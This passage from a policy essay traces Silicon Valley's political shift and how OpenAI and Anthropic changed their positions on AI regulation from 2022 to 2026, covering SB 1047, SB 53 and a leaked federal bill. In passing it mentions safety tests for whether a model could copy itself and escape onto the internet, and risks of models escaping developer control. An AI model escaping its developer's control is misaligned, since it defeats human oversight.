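Musk's turn looked more sudden. In March 2024 he said he had no plans to donate to any campaign, and by July he had reportedly promised $45 million a month to a super PAC supporting Trump. But his turn may have come earlier than the filings show. Brice and Rapp (2024) warn in *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* that such records leave out groups that don't name their donors, and cite Wall Street Journal reporting on Musk as an example of how large undisclosed donations can be. Musk said in 2025 that he would cut back his political giving, but Fortune (2026) reports that he soon resumed it.

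Semafor suggests that he and Andreessen acted more from resentment than calculation. Both saw themselves as voices of reason about "wokeness" and met waves of criticism online and in the press. Biden had also been at odds with Musk, whom many entrepreneurs admired even if they disliked his politics. These explanations are plausible, and the reporter knows the industry, but nobody can check them against a filing.

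Reid Hoffman, by contrast, backed Democrats. He co-founded LinkedIn, is a venture capitalist at Greylock and was a founding investor in OpenAI. Brice and Rapp found that he and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had each given Democrats more than $55 million between 2020 and September 2024, more than any other prominent Silicon Valley donor in the records at the time. Musk then spent more on one election than Hoffman and Moskovitz combined had given over those four years.

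Hoffman defended Biden by pointing to growth, low unemployment and a record stock market. He was in the same business as Andreessen, faced the same possible tax on unrealized gains and knew at least as much about AI. Andreessen's firm may have had more at stake in crypto, which could explain part of their political difference. But if financial interest or knowledge of AI alone determined an investor's politics, the two men should have ended up much closer together.

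### Did AI start the move?

If AI had started the move to the right, the move should have begun after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI regulation had started it, the move should have begun after 30 October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order requiring AI developers to report certain information to the government.

The move to the right had begun by 2022. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* (Pardes and Burke, October 2022) found that employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta were giving a larger share of their political donations to conservatives than in the two previous election cycles. Pirate Wires found that leading venture capitalists gave far more to Republicans in 2021 and 2022 than in the first half of 2024. Peter Thiel, an investor who had long been on the right, spent $15 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in Arizona in 2022.

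The executive order had no obvious effect on donations either. Eight months after Biden signed it, the venture capitalists in the Pirate Wires count still favoured Democrats by about four to one. Semafor judged that the order reflected a lot of collaboration with the industry, so it is unlikely to have caused a revolt. Andreessen and Horowitz began donating to Fairshake in the same month as the order, but their donations stemmed from the dispute with the SEC over crypto.

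In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, published eight days after the order, Malhotra (2023) considered why technology leaders were falling out with Democrats. Malhotra, who co-wrote the 2017 survey, named antitrust cases, Covid restrictions, arguments over race and merit, and limits on speech. He had no new survey and described part of his explanation as conjecture, so the essay is informed opinion. Still, it is telling that he did not mention AI, because he had studied these people closely.

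AI may have mattered indirectly. The Noahpinion essay points out that technology companies had a bad year in 2022, and that AI was the one promising area afterwards. Investors who had placed most of their hopes on AI had more to lose from even mild rules on it. On this view, progress in AI gave investors who already disliked regulation a stronger reason to act, which would explain why AI appeared on Andreessen and Horowitz's list in 2024 even though the dispute had begun over other issues. The idea is reasonable but hard to test, because crypto enforcement, antitrust suits and the AI boom overlapped.

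Incumbent protection fits this sequence better than the other explanation, at least in the broad sense of resisting rules that burden oneself. Disputes with regulators came first, and the donors' stated complaints were about government. Andreessen and Horowitz feared that Washington would stop them from building AI, and did not say that AI would take away their position or harm the public.

### Beliefs, parties and access

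A donor can change parties without changing any belief if one issue becomes more important to her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder agrees with Democrats on taxes, trade and social issues and with Republicans on regulation. In 2016 the federal government barely regulates her industry, so regulation counts for 20 percent of her decision and she favors Democrats 80 to 20. By 2024 her opinions are the same, but one regulator has sued one of her companies and another is writing rules for her AI product. Regulation now counts for 55 percent of her decision, so she favors Republicans 55 to 45.

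Andreessen and Horowitz's complaints about crypto and AI regulation are consistent with founders' dislike of regulation in 2017. Their tax complaint fits less well, because most founders in 2017 wanted to tax the rich more. Some might have distinguished between taxing income and taxing paper gains, but the survey had no question about this. Founders who switched also had to accept Trump's views on trade and immigration, which most of them had opposed. Either regulation had become very important to them or they had changed their minds about the other issues.

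Some people did change their minds. Leone renounced Trump after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, then endorsed him in 2024. He cited immigration, the budget deficit and foreign policy, none of which is specific to technology. If Malhotra's guess that technology leaders had moved right on Covid and race is correct, they also changed their beliefs, or at least formed beliefs about something new. Only a repeat of the 2017 survey could show how common each kind of switch was.

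Other donors may simply have wanted to be on good terms with the next president. Trump was the clear favourite in July 2024, and Noahpinion noted that backing a likely winner is good business whatever one thinks of him. This doesn't explain Musk very well. Harris replaced Biden later that month and the race tightened, yet Musk went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one side. Donors who only want access normally hedge. The Markup reported that in 2020 the PACs of Google, Amazon and Facebook split their money almost equally between the parties and gave nothing to either presidential campaign.

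Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is a much better example of access-seeking. Brice and Rapp found that he had given nothing directly to candidates in the previous four years and had instead used his company's roughly nonpartisan PAC. In the summer of 2024, Trump threatened to imprison him over money Zuckerberg had steered to local election offices in 2020. Riccardi reports that Zuckerberg then began to praise Trump, gave $1 million to the inauguration fund and co-hosted a reception for Republican donors. An inauguration gift pays for ceremonies after the election, so it cannot help anyone win, but it can buy goodwill, and $1 million is a small amount to spend on that when the incoming president has talked about imprisoning the donor.

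After several technology leaders dined at the White House in September 2025, former Trump adviser Stephen Bannon said they were "all in for themselves" and would change sides as soon as his movement stumbled, according to The Washington Post. That seems likely for donors like Zuckerberg but less likely for Andreessen, who would first have to be convinced that Democrats had become the party of lighter regulation.

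## OpenAI: from asking for licences in 2023 to opposing state rules

Andreessen and Horowitz disliked government rules before AI mattered much to their business, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, started with nearly the opposite view. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that could put OpenAI out of business. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval for AI systems would be disastrous. In 2026 OpenAI moved partly back towards his 2023 position.

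The table lists each position OpenAI took and the circumstances at the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Date | What OpenAI wanted | Its models at the time | Rules under discussion | Main competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | No "high-risk" label for GPT-3 in Europe | GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 | Draft EU AI Act | Google |
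| May 2023 | A US agency to license future models | GPT-4, a fluent writer that often made things up | EU AI Act; no US licensing bill close to passing | Google, Anthropic |
| August 2024 | Federal rules in place of California's SB 1047 | GPT-4o, which handled text, images and speech | SB 1047 | Google, Anthropic, Meta's open-weight Llama models |
| March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing and relief from state laws | Reasoning models, which work through problems step by step | 781 state bills | The same, plus xAI and China's open-weight DeepSeek |
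| May 2025 | No government approval before release | The same, with 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | A planned Senate bill to loosen rules | The same |
| June 2026 | Compulsory federal testing, and some state laws | Agents that could do hours of programming alone | State safety laws; a possible federal framework | Google, Anthropic, Chinese open-weight developers |

### A licence for future models

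Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three specific reforms, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take a licence away, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

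Altman wanted the licence to cover only the most advanced developers. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, but he would have preferred one based on what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Under his proposal, small companies, researchers and open-source projects might face some rules but would not need a licence. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he told Senator Peter Welch. This exemption is good evidence that OpenAI was not trying to crush its small competitors.

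The proposal would also have restricted OpenAI very little at the time. Altman said the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It would not have covered existing models, which he called "relatively weak and deeply imperfect", so OpenAI could have kept selling everything it sold in 2023. A start-up would have needed a licence as soon as it grew large enough to challenge OpenAI. Altman saw some benefit in having few companies at the frontier, because governments could watch them more easily, but he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice.

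Others at the hearing raised the risk of regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman and also wanted an agency, warned against rules with "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that the companies agencies regulate usually end up controlling them, and suggested letting injured people sue instead.

But there was also evidence that Altman meant what he said. Marcus, who has often criticised OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Altman said he owned no shares in the company. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, did not think a new agency was needed, so Altman was not just repeating an industry position.

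### Lobbying in Europe

OpenAI had been less enthusiastic about the European Union's AI Act, which was close to passing. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and sets strict requirements, including human oversight, for those it classes as high-risk. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained European Commission records showing that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the draft as early as June 2022, almost a year before Altman's testimony.

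In a paper for European officials that September, OpenAI wrote: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Some of its objections to the draft were sensible. The draft exempted companies that forbade high-risk uses of their general-purpose systems, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that a company could keep its exemption by not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting companies that regularly checked for misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it. It also wanted to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time.

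These changes would have rewarded precautions that OpenAI said it already took, and kept its products out of the strictest category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised the paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate". The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave their developers a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the outcome.

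On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate to require licences, Altman said that the current draft of the EU's AI Act "would be overregulating", as DW (2023) reported. He told journalists in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that European policymakers had requested the 2022 paper, that the Act had changed a great deal since then, and that OpenAI supported the Act's goals.

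Someone could honestly hold both of Altman's positions that month. A person who worries mainly about future systems might want those licensed and see no point in treating GPT-3 as dangerous. But OpenAI also supported the rule that would burden it later while resisting the one that would burden it soon. Accounts in which OpenAI welcomed regulation until 2024 and then changed its mind leave this out.

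### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. A model also had to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

Some rough arithmetic shows how large that is. Suppose one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take

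10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 69 million hours of chip time. That costs about $139 million, and would keep 16,000 chips busy for six months. Meta's largest model in the summer of 2024 had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the limit. The bill was therefore aimed mostly at the next generation of models, as Altman's licence had been.

Developers of these models would have had to test them for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. A catastrophe meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An outside auditor would have checked each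 developer every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

Legislators softened the bill in mid-August 2024, partly in response to requests from Anthropic. They removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, along with criminal penalties for lying to it. The amended bill required developers to take reasonable care, an easier standard to meet than the earlier "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It no longer allowed the attorney general to seek penalties for poor safety practices before harm had occurred or become imminent. A company that modified somebody else's model would become legally responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million on the changes.

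Like Altman's proposal to the Senate, the amended bill used a computing threshold, required tests and independent audits, and exempted small developers. It was milder in one important way, because it did not require developers to have a licence. But it was a state bill close to passing, and a court could have enforced it against OpenAI's next model.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024, after the main amendments, to say that the company opposed the bill (OpenAI 2024). Kwon supported the bill's aim but wanted regulation of frontier models to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". He argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs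 would leave California.

The argument about expertise is reasonable. States would have struggled to hire people who understand both AI and biological weapons, and federal agencies hold classified information that states don't. The warning that people would leave California is weaker, because the bill covered any developer doing business there, wherever its offices were. Kwon also compared AI to the telephone, which he said the federal government had primarily regulated, but state commissions shared that work for most of the telephone's history.

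Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right. Kwon did object to state officials enforcing safety plans, but he did not identify a test or report that OpenAI would find too expensive. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They would have given official backing to a federal AI safety institute, shared computing resources with researchers and paid for AI education, but none would have required developers to test their models.

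DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's approach to safety and its opposition to the bill.

### Who stood where, and who should have

The bill covered only the largest developers, which makes it a good test of the two explanations. If incumbent protection explains people's positions, large companies would oppose the bill, and investors in small companies would support it, or at least not mind it, because it burdens only their larger rivals. If fear of social harm explains them, anyone who thinks large models are dangerous and that the rules would help would support it.

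| Actor | Stake in the bill | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its next models would probably be covered | Opposed |
| Google | The same | Opposed |
| Meta | The same, and others could modify its open-weight models | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Its next models would probably be covered | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support |
| Elon Musk | Owned xAI, which was building models of this size | Supported |
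| Andreessen Horowitz | Invested mostly in companies too small to be covered | Opposed |

OpenAI, Google and Meta acted as would be expected of incumbents protecting their position. Meta had another reason to do so, since it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. The $10 million rule eased this problem, but Meta would still have been responsible for versions that others had modified cheaply.

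Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls this waffling and says Anthropic had to be dragged into support. That seems harsh, because Anthropic had asked for specific changes, got many of them, and then gave mild support to a bill that would cost it money and spare its small rivals. A company trying only to protect its profits would have kept quiet or joined OpenAI in opposing the bill. But Anthropic's support might also have won it goodwill with safety-minded staff and customers, so the letter is only moderate evidence of fear.

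Musk announced his support for the bill on 26 August and called it a tough decision. He had called for AI regulation for years, and in March 2023 had backed a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Fear of social harm is a simpler explanation for his support than a wish to slow OpenAI and the other companies ahead of xAI. The bill's duties would have fallen on xAI too, and a fixed cost is a greater burden for a company with fewer customers. Party loyalty doesn't explain much either, since Musk and Andreessen had endorsed the same presidential candidate six weeks earlier but took opposite sides on the bill.

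Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. The firm's opposition is puzzling because hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on a single model. The firm could have had several commercial reasons for opposing the bill. Many start-ups build their products on open-weight models from companies such as Meta, and would have to pay for a substitute if Meta stopped releasing them. Some companies the firm had invested in, including xAI and the French developer Mistral, were large or hoped to become so. The firm may also have expected California to lower the thresholds later. These reasons fit a looser version of the incumbent-protection explanation. Ideology could explain the letter equally well, since many technology founders in the 2017 survey opposed regulating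 industries in which they had no stake.

Opposition to SB 1047 extended well beyond AI companies. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom in a letter of harm to California's "innovation economy", and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

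The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. His stated reason for the veto was therefore the exemption for small developers, which Altman had thought essential in 2023. The AI Now Institute instead attributes the veto to immense pressure. Both may have influenced Newsom, and a governor would not admit to such pressure in a veto message.

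### From federal rules to voluntary ones

Kwon's letter had praised President Biden's executive order on AI as the kind of federal policy that should come before state laws. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. If OpenAI had objected to state rules only because it thought regulating AI was a federal job, this was a good time to ask for binding federal rules.

On 13 March Lehane (2025), a strategist who had advised the crypto industry and now ran OpenAI's global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan. Companies could work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", letting it test their models and learn about the risks. In return, they would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a bill that had been vetoed more than five months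 earlier. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, which later became a subject of dispute.

Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills that year. His count included any bill that touched on AI, and many would have had little effect on a developer like OpenAI. His other main argument concerned China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January, and Lehane wrote that it showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He added that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

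TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reports that Google, like OpenAI, asked for a federal policy that would override state laws. Unlike Google, OpenAI had spent 2023 calling for licences, and Fortune (2025) contrasted its new request with the many times Altman had begged for regulation.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to a transcript by Coconote.

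Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarises Altman's answer as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before releasing them. That is broader than Cruz's question about prior approval, since a company can vet its own model without anyone's permission. Cruz's wording also made it difficult to answer anything but yes. Even so, a licence is a form of prior approval, and two years earlier Altman had agreed with a senator who compared licensing an AI system to licensing a nuclear reactor. Now he did not think the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, though he said they could be helpful. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

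### A partial return in 2026

OpenAI (2026), a policy agenda published on 3 June 2026, supported three state laws or bills on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They require large developers to report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI also wanted Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. It asked the government to watch for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It proposed that a comprehensive federal law, once in place, would override state laws on the same risks.

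OpenAI gave up little by supporting the California and New York laws, because both had already passed. Its support for SB 315 in Illinois is better evidence of its views on state rules, because the governor did not sign that bill until July. That month, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Altman had asked for independent audits in 2023, and SB 1047 would have required them too.

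The federal proposal is also a clear change from March 2025, when everything was to be voluntary. OpenAI still had to rely on voluntary arrangements that autumn. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said that the Trump administration had reviewed OpenAI's new model, Astra, and that the company had "of course" agreed. He expected such work with government safety institutes to become more important as models improved. Meanwhile, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was helping to fund Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation.

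### Why the position moved

One possible explanation is that a licensing requirement stopped being useful to OpenAI once strong open-weight models appeared. Under Salop and Scheffman's theory, a firm gains little from raising its rivals' costs if customers can switch to a free model from a Chinese company that the requirement doesn't cover. Lehane's warnings about DeepSeek fit this explanation well.

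The dates fit less well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 five months before DeepSeek released R1. Leaked copies of Meta's first Llama model had been circulating since March 2023, two months before Altman asked for licences, and he still proposed to exempt open-source developers. Open-weight competition was also stronger in 2026, when OpenAI moved back toward supporting compulsory rules. Meta's release of a much better Llama model in July 2024 might have influenced the letter to Wiener, but Kwon mentioned open models only in passing.

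OpenAI's support for binding rules shrank even though, by its own account, the danger from AI had grown. It never said publicly that it had come to think AI was less dangerous, and Kwon and Lehane both wrote about biological and nuclear risks. In February 2025, a month before Lehane's proposals, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Altman had suggested a similar capability as a trigger for licensing in 2023.

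A more plausible version is that OpenAI grew more worried about losing to China. Altman had raised this risk in 2023, when he told Welch that badly designed rules might slow American companies and let China move ahead. An executive could sincerely believe in 2025 that it had become the larger danger. That belief would be a kind of fear of displacement, though it would also suit a company that wanted fewer rules.

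OpenAI generally explains changes in its positions by pointing to adaptability, which it lists among its principles. It says it must be "prepared to update our positions as we learn more". That is sensible in a fast-changing field, but it could justify any change of position. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had said what it learned between 2023 and 2025 that made prior approval a bad idea.

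The AI Now Institute argues that the companies' support for rules faded as political power shifted toward people who opposed regulation. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi similarly guesses that Altman was "just doing his best to represent his business" and fitting in with the mood. The change of president explains OpenAI's positions in 2025 better than anything else. Lehane opened his proposals with a quotation from Trump, and Altman dropped his prepared remarks to praise what Cruz had said about American innovation.

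But the AI Now Institute's own example covers the fifteen months between Altman's first testimony and the letter against SB 1047. Biden was president throughout, and Democrats controlled California, so party politics can't explain that part of the change, although prominent Democrats' opposition to the bill made it easier for OpenAI to oppose it without offending the party.

What each rule would cost OpenAI explains more of its record than the other readings do. OpenAI resisted European obligations on products it already sold, proposed a licence for products that didn't yet exist, and opposed a bill that would have exposed its next model to lawsuits. It later accepted laws that mostly require reports and audits. This record is consistent with an incumbent protecting itself, though there is little sign that OpenAI tried to use rules against small competitors. The main exception is Altman's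 answer to Cruz. Congress was not about to pass a licensing law, so repeating his old proposal would have cost OpenAI nothing, and the politics of the hearing explain his answer better.

OpenAI's 2026 agenda would require the government to test the most capable models, but it does not include an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence. Altman proposed such an agency in 2023, and its power over licences was the part of his proposal that could have hurt OpenAI the most.

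## Anthropic: a developer that asks for regulation

Anthropic has asked for more regulation as its models have improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, according to *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). In June 2026, the same month as OpenAI's agenda, Anthropic asked for a government power much like the one OpenAI had dropped. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government should be able to block a dangerous AI model or reverse its release, citing the Federal Aviation Administration as an example.

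### From disclosure to a power to block

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Anthropic had cautiously supported, the company focused on disclosure. On 8 September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that was still before the legislature. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement.

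Amodei later said he had started with disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. Detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the worst risks, while disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws. By June 2026 he thought lawmakers had that evidence, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wanted compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

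Anthropic asked for regulation after its own models advanced, which is consistent with a fear of social harm. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and several states were already passing laws, so the timing is only weak evidence of its motive.

Its position on state laws has been less steady than its position on testing.

| Date | Anthropic's position on overriding state AI laws |
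|---|---|
| June 2025 | Opposed a federal ban on state AI laws that came with no federal rules |
| September 2025 | Preferred federal rules but endorsed SB 53 without waiting for them |
| February 2026 | Opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards |
| June 2026 | Opposed it unless Congress passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks |
| October 2026 | Had circulated a draft federal bill that would override several state safety laws |
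| November 2026 | Wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that most state laws could exceed |

The June 2026 wording comes from *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026). The November wording is Amodei's, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also recalled fighting the 2025 ban in public.

Anthropic also paid to promote its views. On 12 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit founded by Republican and Democratic strategists. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. It said then that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the nonprofit could not use them to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned this condition.

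The condition matters less than it seems to, because a gift for education can free a group's other money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. A $10 million gift restricted to education would let it spend the whole $20 million on elections. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that Public First Action has ties to two super PACs, one for each party. The group also had other donors' money to spend. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before the second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter.

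### Two opposite charges of capture

David Sacks, an investor, held a fundraiser for Trump in 2024 and was leading AI policy at the White House by October 2025. That month he accused Anthropic of a calculated strategy of regulatory capture based on scaremongering. He believed the company was paying lobbyists to drive a frenzy of state regulation that would keep newcomers from developing large models, according to another essay on Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026). Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report in The Information, says that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had also criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly. Some of the criticism was that he exaggerates the dangers of open models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones.

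Anthropic replied in its February announcement that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It denied trying to hold back smaller developers and said that disclosure rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

Metcalf (2025) makes the charge more carefully in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warning that firms with money and political power can easily turn safety rules for a new technology to their own profit, and that writers on AI safety have given this too little attention. This general warning applies to Anthropic but doesn't prove that the company has done this.

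Sacks thinks talk of safety produces too much regulation, while Yew and Judge (2025) think it produces too little. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, they argue that companies use safety techniques, such as their own evaluations of their models, to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. People call both of these capture, but they would lead to different laws. If Sacks is right, we would expect Anthropic to back rules too expensive for newcomers to meet, rather than the cheap rules we would expect if Yew and Judge are right, which would leave the important decisions to the developers.

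### Whom SB 53 burdens

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a limit also reported in *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties, and a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has none.

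The law could still hold back a challenger that has just crossed its threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $5 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, would spend about 0.06 percent. The larger company would have a real advantage, but training one model of this size costs more than $100 million, and a developer that can afford that is unlikely to give up over another $5 million.

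Sacks's claim about who drove the state laws also looks weak for SB 53. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists three sponsors, all advocacy groups, and many supporters, including labour and civil society organisations. Anthropic is the only frontier developer named among the supporters.

SB 53 exempts small firms, so a company that wanted to crush them should have opposed it. Anthropic supported it, which counts heavily against Sacks's version of the charge. But its support is poor evidence of sacrifice, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and test results. The law required little more of Anthropic and made rivals that disclosed less publish this information too.

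Legislators had also cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic earned in about an hour at the end of 2025. They dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept developers' assessments of internally used models confidential. Each developer writes the safety plan that the state holds it to, which is fairly close to what Yew and Judge describe. Still, a company can't quietly abandon its plan once the law requires it to follow one.

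### Chips and Chinese competitors

Export controls are a better example for anyone who suspects Anthropic of protecting its market. The company wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to America's adversaries. To that end, Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.

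These rules burden Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude, and chip makers such as Nvidia. Anthropic would lose little, because it already refuses to offer Claude in mainland China or to companies under Chinese control. It did lose customers when it made that decision. Amodei says he supports export controls because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anyone who believed this would ask for the controls, but so would a company that only wanted to handicap its cheapest competitors, so we can infer almost nothing about Anthropic's motives from its support.

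### The draft that leaked

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could stop a model, and it would have to petition a federal court to do so. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

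Outside evaluators would check the developers and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. In June Amodei had wanted this work done either by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorised and inspected.

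The draft would also have overridden the parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, three laws Anthropic had supported, that deal with disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Both would override much the same state laws, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

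The draft infuriated safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to weigh the harm to a model's developer and users from blocking it, but did not mention the harm from leaving it on the market. He thought the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

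Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have removed so much state law.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He also promised to rewrite the section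 on state laws.

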